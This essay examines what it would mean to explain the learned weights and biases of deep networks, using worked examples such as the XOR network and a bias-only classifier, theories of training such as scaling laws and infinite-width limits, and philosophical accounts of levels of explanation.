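# Explaining the learned weights and biases of deep networks

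## What it would mean to explain a learned number

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function that turns a list of input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or codes that stand for words, into a list of output numbers. It works in layers of simple steps, and a network with several layers is called deep. Language models and modern image classifiers are deep networks. What a network does depends on its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers start with random values and let an automatic procedure called training adjust them using examples. Large language models have billions or even trillions of parameters, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand*, and researchers have no idea how to choose good values in advance. After training, anyone who has the file can read every value to the last digit, but usually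 nobody can explain why a particular value is 0.3 rather than 0.1, and it isn't obvious what an explanation would look like.

### Weights, biases, activations and training

The basic part of a network is the unit, or neuron. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, then adds up the products and a further number called the bias. It passes the total, z, through a simple function. A weight sets how strongly one unit's output affects another's total, while a bias shifts the total by the same amount whatever the data. A popular function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, written max(0, z), which replaces a negative total with zero.

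A network small enough to write out in full computes the logical exclusive-or, XOR, whose output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. This version comes from Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville's textbook *Deep Learning*, and Cinar and Gaussier (2017) use it in their lecture slides:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
y = h₁ − 2h₂

The network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, an output y, and between them a hidden layer of two units, h₁ and h₂. Its nine parameters are four weights into the hidden units, all equal to 1; two hidden biases, 0 and −1; two weights into the output, 1 and −2; and an output bias of 0. The values of h₁ and h₂ are called activations, and they depend on the input, while the parameters stay the same for every input.

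| Inputs | h₁ | h₂ | Output y | Output if h₂ is held at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one 0, one 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The textbook's authors picked these nine numbers by hand. For anything much larger, training has to find them. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list what goes into it: an architecture (the layout of the units), a dataset, a loss (a score for how badly the network does on the data), and a learning rule together with starting values. In its simplest form the rule is gradient descent:

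θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ(t) stands for all the parameters after t steps and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L lists, for each parameter, how fast the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Each step moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and training repeats this many times. The online textbook Dive into Deep Learning points out that most loss functions in deep learning have no analytical solution, which means algebra can't give their lowest point directly.

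Language models use an architecture called the transformer, which processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Its layers contain attention heads, which compute, for each token, how much information to draw from each earlier token. The heads in a layer have their own weights and run independently, and the layer then combines their results. Training adjusts the weights inside the heads but doesn't change the number of heads. People choose that number before training, along with other design numbers, or hyperparameters, such as the number of layers and the learning rate.

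### Three puzzles

People who complain that nobody understands the numbers in a network tend to conflate three questions. The first is why a learned parameter has its particular value. The second is why a design number has its value, such as why a model has 96 attention heads in a layer and not 80. The third is about clamping, and asks what the network will do if someone holds certain activations at a chosen value and lets the rest run as usual.

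Explaining a parameter's value has to involve training, since training produced it. Design numbers, by contrast, were chosen by a person, perhaps after trying several, by copying an earlier model, or for reasons that have little to do with learning. For example, IBM says in an explainer on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that one of the model's dimensions, 12,288, is a multiple of 32, which suits the chips that do the arithmetic.

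An experimenter can study clamping in a finished network without knowing how its parameters arose. Holding h₂ at zero in the XOR network changes the output to x₁ + x₂, so the network adds its inputs instead of comparing them, as the last column of the table shows. Anyone can predict this from the three equations. Researchers can also overwrite activations in a language model, but Quanta Magazine notes that having all the numbers does not let them predict how the model will respond even to an ordinary new prompt. Someone could also predict the effect of every clamp on a network and still not know why training gave a bias the value −1.

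### Four things "explain" can mean

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adopts an account of explanation from one tradition in the philosophy of science. To explain something, on this account, is to identify what made the difference to it, and so to be able to say what would have happened had things been different. People who ask for an explanation of a learned number may mean any of four things, and some of these meet this test much better than others.

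The easiest explanation to produce is a **replay**. Under the learning rule, each parameter ends at its starting value minus η times the sum of all its gradients during training. Simon and colleagues stress that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient during training, so anyone with the data, the code and the seed (the number that fixes the random choices) can in principle repeat the run and watch 0.3 appear. This gives a complete causal history, but it is close to useless. Replays can show what would have happened under different conditions, but each answer requires another training run and gives little idea of what the next run will show.

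Mechanistic interpretability is the effort to reverse engineer the algorithms that trained networks have learned. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue that perfect knowledge of a network's arithmetic does not by itself bring understanding of the network. In their companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they consider the full record of the steps a network takes on one input, which is far shorter than a log of every training step. They accept this record as a valid explanation, causal and consistent, but not as a good one, because it is so complex.

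A learned number can also be explained by the **job** it does. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the functional role of a network component by what activates it and what happens afterward, preferably both. The same approach can work for a parameter. The −1 in the XOR network keeps h₂ at zero unless both inputs are 1, and without it the output could not drop back to 0 when both inputs are 1.

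But knowing a number's job may not explain its exact value. *Scalable Neural Network Decoders for Higher Dimensional Quantum Codes* (2017) gives the example of a single unit with two weights of −12, a bias of 17, and a smooth function that maps any total to a value between 0 and 1. The unit behaves as a NAND gate, meaning its output is near 1 unless both inputs are 1. The totals it can reach are 17, 5 and −7, which give outputs of roughly 1, 0.993 and 0.001. The bias keeps the unit on by default, but a bias of 16 or 19 would do that too, and larger weights with a larger bias would do it better.

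A **derivation** is more demanding. It uses mathematics to get the final value from the data, the loss and the learning rule, without running the training. Physicists explain the period of a pendulum this way. A derivation also lets us answer "what if" questions, because we can change a term in the formula and see how the result changes.

Finally, people often want a **short account** that a person can hold in mind. Ayonrinde and Jaburi tie understanding to compression, as when a table of a pendulum's positions over time is reduced to one equation and a starting point. They add that compression is not enough, since a zip file does not seem to make anything clearer. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, go further, holding that, at least so far, compactness is necessary for any meaningful understanding. They note that a network able to learn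 to recognise objects can be defined in fewer than 100 lines of code but has millions of weights after training.

A derivation of a parameter's value could run to a million terms, and a short account of what the parameter does may not yield its value. Someone who asks why a bias is 0.3 and not 0.1 probably wants a short derivation, which exists for at least one kind of bias.

### A bias that theory predicts

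Take a classifier that sorts examples into positive and negative, and strip it down until its only parameter is an output bias b. It ignores its input and gives every example the same probability of being positive:

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−b))

Train it on cross-entropy, the standard loss for this kind of task, which adds −ln q for each positive example and −ln(1 − q) for each negative one. If a share p of the examples is positive, the average loss is

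L(b) = −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q)

The slope of q with respect to b is q(1 − q), and with that the slope of the loss simplifies:

dL/db = −p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = q − p

Gradient descent comes to rest where the slope is zero, which means q = p. Solving for the bias gives

b = ln( p / (1 − p) )

For p = 0.2 this is ln(0.25), or −1.39. The slope is negative below that point and positive above it, so there is only one minimum. Gradient descent with small enough steps reaches it from any starting value, so the seed doesn't affect the final bias.

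This satisfies every sense of "explain". The bias serves to record how common positives are, its value can be calculated from the data without any training, and the explanation fits in a line. It also answers the original question, since in this classifier a bias of 0.3 means that about 57.4 per cent of the examples were positive, and a bias of 0.1 would have meant 52.5 per cent.

Practitioners use the formula to set the output bias before training. *Classification on imbalanced data*, a tutorial for the widely used machine-learning library TensorFlow, trains a network to detect card fraud in a dataset with 492 frauds among 284,807 transactions, for which the formula gives −6.36. Starting the output bias at that value cuts the untrained network's loss from 1.31 to 0.012, because its initial predictions already reflect how rare fraud is. The network then doesn't have to learn this in its first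 passes through the data. The tutorial's network is larger than the stripped-down one, with 29 inputs, a hidden layer of 16 ReLU units and 497 parameters in total. The formula gives only the starting value of one parameter, which training then changes along with the other 496, for which the tutorial gives no formula.

### What a hidden layer changes

With a hidden layer, the prediction for example i becomes qᵢ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·hᵢ + b))), where hᵢ is the list of hidden activations on that example and w is the list of weights from the hidden units to the output. The slope of the loss with respect to b is the average of all the qᵢ, minus the share of positives, p. This slope is zero wherever training fully converges, so the average prediction still equals p there. But this condition no longer gives b directly, because it now involves every other parameter in the network, and one would have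 to know those first.

The way the parameters combine is easiest to see without the ReLU. Dive into Deep Learning shows that the two layers then collapse into one, whose total offset is W₂b₁ + b₂, where b₁ is the hidden biases, W₂ the outgoing weights and b₂ the output bias. Suppose there is one hidden unit with an outgoing weight of 2, and the offset that best fits the data is −1.39. A hidden bias of 0 and an output bias of −1.39 give that offset, and so do a hidden bias of −1 and an output bias of 0.61. The loss is the same either way, so the data determine only the total, and the split depends on the starting values and the path of training. With the ReLU, the layers no longer collapse, because a hidden bias affects the output only on inputs for which its unit is above zero. The offset is still split between the hidden and output biases, but the split varies from one input to the next.

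The error surface also no longer has a single minimum. Coetzee and Stonick (1996), in *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, searched the error surfaces of two small test problems for points where the slope is zero in every direction, and found very many. Most were saddle points, where the error still falls in some direction, so the 488 in the title is not the number of places where training would end. The XOR network still has multiple minima, because swapping its two hidden units, together with their weights and biases, changes the parameters but not the output. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025) survey many such symmetries in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*.

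A learned parameter may have no final value to explain. Yang, Arora and Bachmann (2025), in *Dissecting a Small Artificial Neural Network*, studied the simplest possible XOR network, again with nine parameters, and found that training efficiently brought the loss towards zero while the weights and biases kept drifting. A parameter's last value therefore depends partly on when someone stopped the run. The bias-only classifier has a similar problem when every example is negative. In that case p is 0, the formula gives minus infinity, and the bias falls for as long as training lasts.

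### Four views of the gap

The short derivation that explains the classifier's one bias isn't available for a language model with billions of parameters, and researchers disagree about what that means. Simon and colleagues think the obstacle is complexity and that a mathematical theory of training, already emerging, will describe the important properties of the final weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think the variables that matter in a network's computation are generally not its neurons or parameters, so a single weight is the wrong level at which to look for an explanation. Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, are looking for a better way to divide up a network, since neurons, attention heads and whole layers don't always match individual computations. On this view, the parameters can be explained once the right parts are found. Lillicrap and Kording argue that the values mostly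 store information about a complicated world, so a short explanation of them may not exist.

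## The view that a theory of training is missing and on its way

The most optimistic of the four views is that a theory of training will arrive fairly soon. Simon and colleagues, fourteen researchers at American universities, institutes and one company, published the main statement of this view in April 2026. They call the hoped-for theory learning mechanics and list ten open problems that they expect it to solve within the next decade.

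Their optimism starts from the fact that people wrote the equations that govern training, whereas researchers in most sciences have to infer the equations from observation. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," they write, and they see complexity as the central challenge. Each parameter's update depends on all the other parameters, the result is sensitive to the design numbers, and nobody has found a simple description of the data. On this view, we still lack a way to work out the consequences of the equations.

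It is extremely hard to calculate the path of a turbulent flow of water through a pipe, but engineers can predict whether the flow will be turbulent by using the Reynolds number, which combines the pipe's diameter with the water's speed, density and viscosity. Simon and colleagues want results of this kind for the training of deep networks.

### Five lines of evidence

The case that such a theory is emerging rests on five bodies of work. Theorists have solved some simplified networks exactly, such as those without the ReLU step, and have found that networks become simpler to describe as their size goes to infinity. Experimenters have found short formulas for some overall measurements, including the loss.

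Theorists have also made progress on the settings that engineers choose for training. If an engineer doubles both the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples in each update) and halves the number of steps, simple gradient descent often follows nearly the same path. Theorists can derive this rule by treating training as a smooth flow with random noise added.

The last piece of evidence is that different networks often end up alike. Two image generators with different architectures can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise, and as language models improve, their internal activations become more like those of vision models. This suggests that one theory could cover many networks. But Simon and colleagues acknowledge recent work which found that the resemblance between activations depends heavily on how one measures it. Networks with different weights can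 also have similar activations, so this evidence supports a theory of what networks represent more than a theory of their individual parameters.

### What the theory would leave out

The paper sets seven requirements for learning mechanics: it should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. To be fundamental, it should start from the equations of training, and any assumptions it makes about the weights along the way should eventually be derived. To be useful, it should greatly reduce the trial and error in choosing hyperparameters, help people design datasets, and give work on AI safety firmer foundations.

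A "comprehensive" theory should cover the training process, the hidden activations and the final weights in a single picture, but it shouldn't describe everything, since a complete description would be as large as what it describes. A "humble" theory should come with known limits. The authors expect the theory to break down for many small or handcrafted networks, and the nine-parameter XOR network is both.

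For modern networks with hundreds of billions of parameters, they write that a theory that tracks individual parameters in practical systems "seems all but hopeless". They aim instead at aggregate statistics, which summarise many parameters or activations at once. So even if the programme succeeds completely, it probably won't explain why one bias in a language model is 0.3 and not 0.1. It might predict how widely the biases in that layer should spread and how a higher learning rate would change the spread. We would then know that 0.3 is an unremarkable value, which is still an explanation, but a much weaker one.

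### The gas analogy

Giving up on individual parts has worked before. Imbue's *learning mechanics* is the transcript of a podcast by Imbue, the AI company that funds Simon's research, and in it he asks the listener to imagine a box with 100 particles of gas. Even someone who knows all the laws of physics will struggle to say much about it, because there are 100 positions and 100 velocities to follow and the particles keep interacting. Oddly, the problem gets easier with more particles. A lungful of air has more than 10²⁰ of them, and it obeys a very short law:

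PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure, V the volume, n the amount of gas, T the temperature and R a constant. The law has no term for any particular molecule, and a single molecule has no pressure. The law works because random differences between individual molecules average out. For a typical average over N independent particles, the relative error shrinks like 1/√N, which is 10 per cent for 100 particles and one part in ten billion for 10²⁰.

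Simon also draws on the history of the gas laws. Experimenters first found separate relations between pressure, volume and temperature, and those regularities helped people guess that gases consist of small molecules bouncing around. It would have been much harder to start with molecules and arrive at a quantity like pressure that nobody had yet measured. He thinks deep learning is at a similar stage, with a handful of reliable empirical laws that need explaining.

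### Scaling laws

The best known of these laws concern the test loss, which is the loss on examples that the network did not see in training. It depends on every parameter, so one might expect it to be unpredictable. But within a family of architectures it falls along a smooth curve as the networks grow. If N is the number of parameters, and there is enough data and computation, the curve is a power law:

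L(N) = a N^(−α)

The constants a and α are positive. Taking logarithms gives ln L = ln a − α ln N, which is a straight line with slope −α. Researchers can therefore train several small models, fit a line through their losses, and extend it to predict the loss of a larger model before training it. Laws of the same form hold for the amounts of data and computation. Many versions add a constant for the loss that no model can remove, since even a perfect model could not always guess the next word.

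The exponent α has large practical consequences. If α were 0.1, halving the loss would take 2¹⁰, or about a thousand, times as many parameters. If α were 0.05, halving the loss would take about a million times as many.

Both a and α come from fitting the line to measurements. Simon and colleagues say that nobody knows why the loss follows a power law or what sets the exponent. One proposal is that data such as images vary in far fewer directions than they have pixels, and that the number of these directions determines α. Other researchers point to power laws in the structure of the tasks, or to superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. The architecture and the training algorithm may also matter. The measured exponents don't look like the simple fractions that a short argument might produce.

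The paper suggests that a decisive test of any such theory is whether it can predict the exponents from first principles. No existing theory can do this reliably in realistic settings, though the paper notes recent progress. The theory of gases passed the equivalent test by using the motion of molecules to explain why, at a fixed temperature, pressure varies as volume to the power −1.

Scaling laws are still the most successful aggregate predictions in the field, but such predictions may provide little information about a network's individual parts. Two models with the same loss are at the same point on the curve even if no weight in one matches a weight in the other.

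### The edge of stability

Theorists have got further with a law about the error surface. The surface's sharpness is its curvature in the direction where it curves most (formally, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss). When each step of gradient descent uses the whole dataset, the sharpness typically climbs during training and then levels off near 2/η, where η is the learning rate. With a learning rate of 0.01, it levels off near 200. Jeremy Cohen, one of the fourteen authors, and his collaborators reported this pattern in 2021 in three architectures trained on small colour images, and named the plateau the edge of stability.

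The number 2/η is easy to derive for a single parameter θ with loss L = ½sθ², where s is the sharpness. The gradient is sθ, so a step of gradient descent gives

θ(t+1) = (1 − ηs) θ(t)

If s is below 2/η, the factor in brackets lies between −1 and 1, and θ approaches the minimum. If s is above 2/η, every step overshoots and lands further up the opposite side of the valley. In a real network the valley isn't a perfect parabola, and the growing oscillations push the parameters towards flatter regions, which brings the sharpness back down.

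Later work by Cohen and others separates the path of training into a smooth average flow and oscillations around it. This method predicts quantitatively where the parameters go, and Simon and colleagues report that the predictions match experiments closely. This is about as near as the programme comes to predicting individual parameters in realistic networks, but researchers still have to compute the smooth flow through the whole of training, so the method is closer to rerunning a smoothed version of training than to a short derivation. Researchers also can't explain quantitatively why sharpness rises in such networks in the first place. According to Simon, the plateau appears this cleanly only when every step uses the full dataset, which isn't how companies train language models.

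### Infinitely wide networks

The closest counterpart to a gas with infinitely many molecules is a network whose hidden layers have infinitely many units. Theorists then track the share of units that have any given set of weights, rather than each unit individually. They found that networks can behave in two very different ways in this limit, depending on how the units' contributions to the output are scaled.

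Suppose a network has one hidden layer of N units, and its starting weights are random numbers of size about 1. Before training, the units' contributions to the output are as likely to be negative as positive, so they mostly cancel, and their sum has a size of about √N. Multiplying the sum by 1/√N gives an output of size about 1.

Suppose training has to change the output by about 1. Gradient descent moves all the units in directions that help, so the changes add up instead of cancelling. If every weight moves by 1/√N, the sum changes by about N × 1/√N = √N, and after multiplying by 1/√N, the output changes by about 1. In a very wide network, then, each weight barely has to move, which is called the **lazy** regime.

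If the multiplier is 1/N instead, the same small movements hardly affect the output, so each weight has to move by about 1. This is called the **rich** regime.

| | Lazy | Rich |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplier on the sum | 1/√N | 1/N |
| Size of output before training, for N = 10,000 | about 1 | about 0.01 |
| Distance each weight moves, for N = 10,000 | about 0.01 | about 1 |
| Hidden activations | stay almost as they started | change to suit the data |

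Simon and colleagues reproduce a small experiment from a 2019 work by Chizat and others that shows this difference. A network with 200 hidden ReLU units is trained to imitate a "teacher" network with only three, on inputs of two numbers each. With a large multiplier on the output, the loss falls even though the hidden units' weights hardly change. With a small multiplier, the weights grow and cluster around the directions of the teacher's three units.

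In the lazy regime, training barely changes each weight, so a weight is 0.3 mainly because its random starting value was about 0.3. What the network learned lies in tiny changes spread over all the weights. The network behaves like linear regression on a fixed set of features, so theorists can calculate the trained function and predict its error on new data. But most networks don't seem to learn this way. The lazy theory often overestimates how many examples a network needs, because real networks form new features. The theory may fit better when a company fine-tunes a language model, meaning it trains a finished model a little further, since recent evidence suggests that the model then stays close to the lazy regime.

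In the rich regime the final weights do reflect the data, as the three directions in the experiment show. But the mathematics is much harder, and no general solution exists.

### Whether units resemble gas atoms

In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording questioned the hope that a brain, like a gas, has a compact description at a level between its cells and its behaviour. They argued that the atoms in a gas are identical and exchangeable, with short memories, while each brain cell may be unique, with a memory that effectively goes back to the animal's birth. Their case about brains rests on an analogy with trained networks, so the contrast should hold for these networks too. After a few collisions, an atom's velocity carries almost no information about its past, whereas a weight is the sum of its starting value and every update since.

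The infinite-width work offers an answer to this objection, although it isn't presented as one. Units in the same hidden layer are exchangeable in the sense that matters, because swapping two of them leaves the output unchanged, as in the XOR network. They don't have to be identical. Molecules in a gas have different speeds, and physicists describe them by the share of molecules at each speed. A population of units can be described in the same way, however specialised the units become. Memory isn't an obstacle either, because the theory follows the population from the start of training and so includes its history.

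But a network's dependence on how it began does make the description longer. When a gas is left alone, its temperature becomes enough to fix the whole distribution of molecular speeds, however the gas began. A network's final weights still depend on its starting point, as the contrast between lazy and rich training shows, and no known equivalent of temperature summarizes them. A unit in a language model may also have thousands of incoming weights, so the population of units has to be described in a space of thousands of dimensions. The description was short in the teacher experiment because the teacher had only three units to copy. For a network trained on text, it might need to be nearly as complicated as the text.

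The population description doesn't resolve a deeper part of Lillicrap and Kording's objection. They hold that a compact model of a brain's computation can't work in domains where the environment itself has no compact description. If they are right, a theory could give the correct equation for the population, and that equation could still have no short solution for any interesting dataset.

Another difficulty is that real networks are not infinitely wide. Simon gives 10,000 as a typical width for a large language model, which is large but far below 10²⁰, and models usually have far more training examples than units in a layer. An infinitely wide network can fit every example in a fixed dataset perfectly, so the scaling law across model sizes disappears from the theory. Theorists therefore also study limits in which the data and the network grow together.

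Many researchers who expect a theory of training believe that practical networks are rough approximations to some ideal infinite network, much as a weather model on a grid approximates a continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis and admit that nobody has yet stated it precisely or proved it. It would be false if finite size gave networks a benefit that nothing else could provide. In the Imbue interview, Simon says he has shown it to be true for one class of models, but those models use fixed random features and don't learn new ones.

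### The critics of 2026

Critics more readily accept that there will be some theory than that it will be broad or useful. They often object that the theory so far has little to do with the frontier language models companies build, and that it has mostly explained things experimenters already knew. The standard counterexample is a method for carrying a good learning rate over from a narrow network to a wide one. In the Imbue interview, Simon calls the method a breakthrough and says it was used a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5, but he gives no details. Critics reply that engineers could have found similar rules by experiment or from a toy model.

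Simon and colleagues anticipated this complaint. They agree that the networks theorists understand are primitive compared with a language model, and that extending the theory to language models will take considerable time. For now they hope for "local theories" of small parts of the process, such as scaling rules, better training algorithms, and methods for tracing a model's behaviour back to particular training examples. This reply is reasonable, but it narrows the claim in their title, because useful rules for separate parts might not add up to one theory.

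One critical reviewer of the paper moved some way towards its position within days. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory* returns to the infinite-width literature and finds that researchers built on earlier results and made predictions that practice confirmed. The reviewer had credited the learning-rate method to one brilliant individual, but it built on earlier work on how signals pass through untrained networks. The reviewer still considers the strong claim "far from established". A full theory would have to explain why networks with so many parameters do well on new examples, why particular architectures work, and which features a network learns, the question that bears most directly on what a given weight is for.

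A different criticism is that the field needs a theory of data more than a theory of training. If sophisticated mathematics about networks still explains so little about language models, perhaps the complexity is in the data. The no-free-lunch theorems partly support this view, because they imply that no learning method can do well on completely arbitrary data. Deep learning must therefore exploit some regularity in real images and text. But different methods can draw different conclusions from the same examples, so the explanation must also include the training process.

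Simon and colleagues respond that both theories are necessary and that learning mechanics includes both, and the reviewer in *Quick Paper Review* agrees that the two are probably complementary. In conversation, the lead authors concede more to the critics. Kunin tells Imbue that theorists have sometimes left the data until last even though it is probably the most important piece. Simon describes the idea that the complexity is really in the data, and suggests simplifying the model as much as possible and then studying how it learns from any kind of data.

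If that is right, even a finished theory of training would need a good description of the data to predict anything about a particular model's weights. The authors hope this description can be short, because networks often seem to learn from a small set of statistics of their data. One of their ten open problems is to identify those statistics for ordinary text or photographs.

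## The view that single parameters are the wrong level of description

Simon and colleagues set individual parameters aside because nobody could track hundreds of billions of them. A more radical view is that tracking them would explain very little even if it were easy. Asking why one weight in a language model is 0.034 is like asking why one molecule in a room is where it is. The answer is a long history of collisions, which doesn't help explain anything people usually want to know, such as why the room is warm. On this view, better mathematics won't usefully explain the weight's value, because the question is at the wrong level.

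The arguments for this are older than deep learning, and most of them concern minds, brains or matter.

### The peg and the board

Putnam (1975), in *Philosophy and our mental life*, wanted to calm the worry that science will one day explain human behaviour as merely mechanical. His best-known example is a wooden peg, which Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, describes before criticising the argument. A board has a round hole 1 inch across and a square hole 1 inch on each side. A cubical peg 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one, because the peg and board are rigid and the peg's face is about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, too long for the round hole.

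In principle, someone could instead list the position of every atom in the peg and the board and deduce which hole the peg will fit. Putnam thought this would be a terrible explanation, or none at all, because almost everything in it is irrelevant. The peg would fit the same hole with its atoms arranged in many other ways, as long as its size, shape and rigidity stayed the same.

According to Lugg, in *Putnam on reductionism*, Putnam argued in 1973 that deducing a system's behaviour from its particles is different from explaining it, because an explanation has to bring out the features that matter. Replaying a network's training is a deduction of this kind, since it reproduces every update without identifying what mattered in the data.

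Lugg wasn't convinced, because one can reply that the particle story explains where the peg goes, but not in a revealing way. Sober makes a similar point by contrasting the particle story with the claim that the peg fits because it is green. That claim is false, since the colour has no effect, whereas the particle story is true and causal but longer than most people want. He considers the choice between broad and detailed explanations a matter of taste.

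Sober also argues that the lower level can contain information that the higher level averages away. Suppose cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, A₁ or A₂. If P stands for smoking and Q for lung cancer, then

Pr(Q | P) = Pr(Q | A₁) Pr(A₁ | P) + Pr(Q | A₂) Pr(A₂ | P)

If A₁ is the more dangerous of the two, the probability for smokers in general is too low for the A₁ group and too high for the other. Networks could pose the same problem. Training with different seeds might produce two kinds of network in equal numbers, all with the same test loss, but with some difference in their parameters that makes one kind fail on 1 per cent of unusual inputs and the other on 9 per cent. Someone who knows only the loss would expect a failure rate of 5 per cent, which is wrong for both kinds.

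This is a good reason to keep the details, but it does little to answer the question about 0.034. Sober is defending an explanation that covers all the atoms. Nobody would say that the position of one atom explains where the peg goes, and one weight is usually just as small a part of the detailed explanation of what a network does.

### Scarlet and red

Stephen Yablo's idea of proportionality gives a more precise test of how much detail an explanation needs. The Brains Blog's *Proportionality* (2021) includes his example of a pigeon named Sophie, who has learned to peck only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. It seems better to say that the red colour caused the peck than that the scarlet colour did, because Sophie would have pecked at any shade of red.

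In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, Yablo defines proportionality by asking what would have happened if things had been different. One possible cause, x, screens off another, y, from an effect if the effect would still have happened had x occurred without y. Red screens off scarlet because the effect would still have happened with another shade of red. A cause is proportional to its effect when it screens off the more specific versions of itself and no less specific version screens it off. The cause has to be enough for the effect without containing anything extra.

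One example is a single unit with two weights of −12 and a bias of 17, which works as a NAND gate. Its output is above one-half whenever the weighted sum of its inputs plus the bias is positive, so the effect of changing the bias is easy to work out.

| Bias | Total with no inputs on, one on, both on | What the unit does |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5, −7, −19 | on only when both inputs are off |
| 16 | 16, 4, −8 | NAND gate |
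| 17 | 17, 5, −7 | NAND gate |
| 19 | 19, 7, −5 | NAND gate |
| 30 | 30, 18, 6 | always on |

Any bias between 12 and 24 gives a NAND gate. "The bias is 17" is therefore too specific to explain why the unit works as a NAND gate, much as scarlet was too specific for Sophie. "The bias is positive" is too general, because a bias of 5 gives a different gate. The proportional cause is that the bias lies between 12 and 24, and this range depends on the weights. If both weights are −a, the bias has to lie between a and 2a, so whether the unit is a NAND gate depends on the ratio of the two parameters rather than on the value of either one alone.

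So "Why is the bias 17 and not 16?" is a badly posed question if someone wants to know why this unit is a NAND gate. But proportionality depends on the effect being explained. When one input is on, the unit's output is 0.993 with a bias of 17 and 0.982 with a bias of 16, so an explanation of the exact output needs the exact bias. The loss depends on exact outputs, so a difference that is irrelevant to what a unit broadly does may still have influenced training.

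Proportionality also can't find a good level by itself. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) argues that a related account by the philosopher James Woodward recommends explanations that are either at too low a level or at such a high level that they are almost empty. An almost empty explanation of why a language model answered "Paris" would be that its parameters were such that it would answer "Paris" to that prompt. This explanation includes exactly enough to account for the effect, but nobody learns anything from it.

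### More is different

The physicist Philip Anderson made another argument in his 1972 essay *More Is Different*. He accepted that everything obeys a few fundamental laws, but denied that a person who knows those laws can reconstruct the rest of the world from them. Large collections of particles behave in ways that need new concepts, and finding these concepts is as fundamental as any other research. For example, Richard Feynman had helped to create the theory that governs electrons, but in the mid-1950s he said that he didn't understand superconductivity, the loss of all electrical resistance in some cold metals. Bardeen, Cooper and Schrieffer explained it in 1957 by describing how electrons in a metal form pairs.

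Researchers who know the equations of training are in a similar position. Anderson's main example of a new kind of behaviour also has a close counterpart in a network. The laws that govern a sugar molecule are the same for left and right, yet each molecule has a definite handedness and keeps it. Physicists call this broken symmetry. In a network, swapping two hidden units together with all their weights leaves the loss unchanged, but a trained network has to have one arrangement or the other. Part of the reason that one weight is 0.034, while the matching weight of the next unit differs, may be as accidental as a molecule's handedness.

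### Marr's levels

Anderson was writing about matter, but a network also computes something. In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr argued that understanding a machine that processes information requires describing it at three levels. The computational level covers what the machine works out and why, the algorithmic level covers how it represents the information and what steps it takes, and the implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. A cash register, for instance, adds prices (computation), may work on decimal digits from right to left, carrying as it goes (algorithm), and may use gears or transistors (implementation). Someone who studied only the gears would have trouble working out that the machine adds.

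The small XOR network fits this scheme well. At the computational level, it determines whether its two inputs differ. Its algorithm is to add the inputs and subtract 2 if both are on. The hidden bias of −1 belongs to the implementation, and it makes sense once we know the algorithm. But nobody can usually say which algorithm the weight of 0.034 in a language model helps to carry out.

Simon and colleagues divide the study of deep learning in a similar way. They want learning mechanics to be its physics and mechanistic interpretability to be its biology, and they expect the two to help each other. A psychology of networks would study behaviour. They compare this scheme to Marr's levels, but the match is loose, because Marr's levels are three descriptions of the same working machine and learning mechanics is largely about how training produces the machine. None of the three fields would normally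 need to explain the third decimal place of the weight of 0.034. A physicist of networks might predict the typical size of the weights in a layer, a biologist might find a mechanism that the weight belongs to, and a psychologist could ignore the weight altogether.

### When a higher level helps

Moving to a higher level helps only if we know which variables to use there and can then safely ignore the details underneath. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, responds to critics of proportionality partly by introducing a condition of this kind, which he calls conditional independence. His *Downward Causation and Levels* illustrates it with chemistry. The forces inside an atom's nucleus matter to chemistry, since without them there would be no stable atoms. But given a few quantities, such as the mass and charge of the nucleus, further facts about the inside of the nucleus make no difference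 to how atoms combine.

Let X be a network's full list of parameters and Y some behaviour of the network. A much shorter list Z, calculated from X, screens off the parameters if every setting of X that gives the same Z also gives the same Y. The total offset of the two-layer network without the ReLU is an exact example. Once we know the total, we learn nothing more about the biases' effect on the output by finding out how much of it comes from the hidden biases and how much from the output biases.

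With the ReLU, the total no longer screens off the two biases. *Autonomy generalised* also describes partial screening off, in which higher-level facts make some lower-level details irrelevant while others still matter. Partial screening off is probably the most we can expect from a summary of a large network.

Woodward also warns against confusing levels with parts. Nuclei and electrons are both parts of molecules, but a chemist must account for the electric forces on the electrons and can ignore most of what happens inside a nucleus. Similarly, a layer contains attention heads and a head contains weights, but this doesn't guarantee that a few numbers can summarise a head well enough for us to ignore its weights.

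Researchers haven't agreed on a suitable Z for language models. Proposals include features, heads, circuits (groups of parts that do a job together) and parameter components. In *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?*, Trott describes this as a gap between levels of analysis. We know roughly what attention heads do in general, which he compares to a matchmaking service for words, and we know the exact arithmetic of each head. But we don't know which behaviours a particular head supports until someone investigates.

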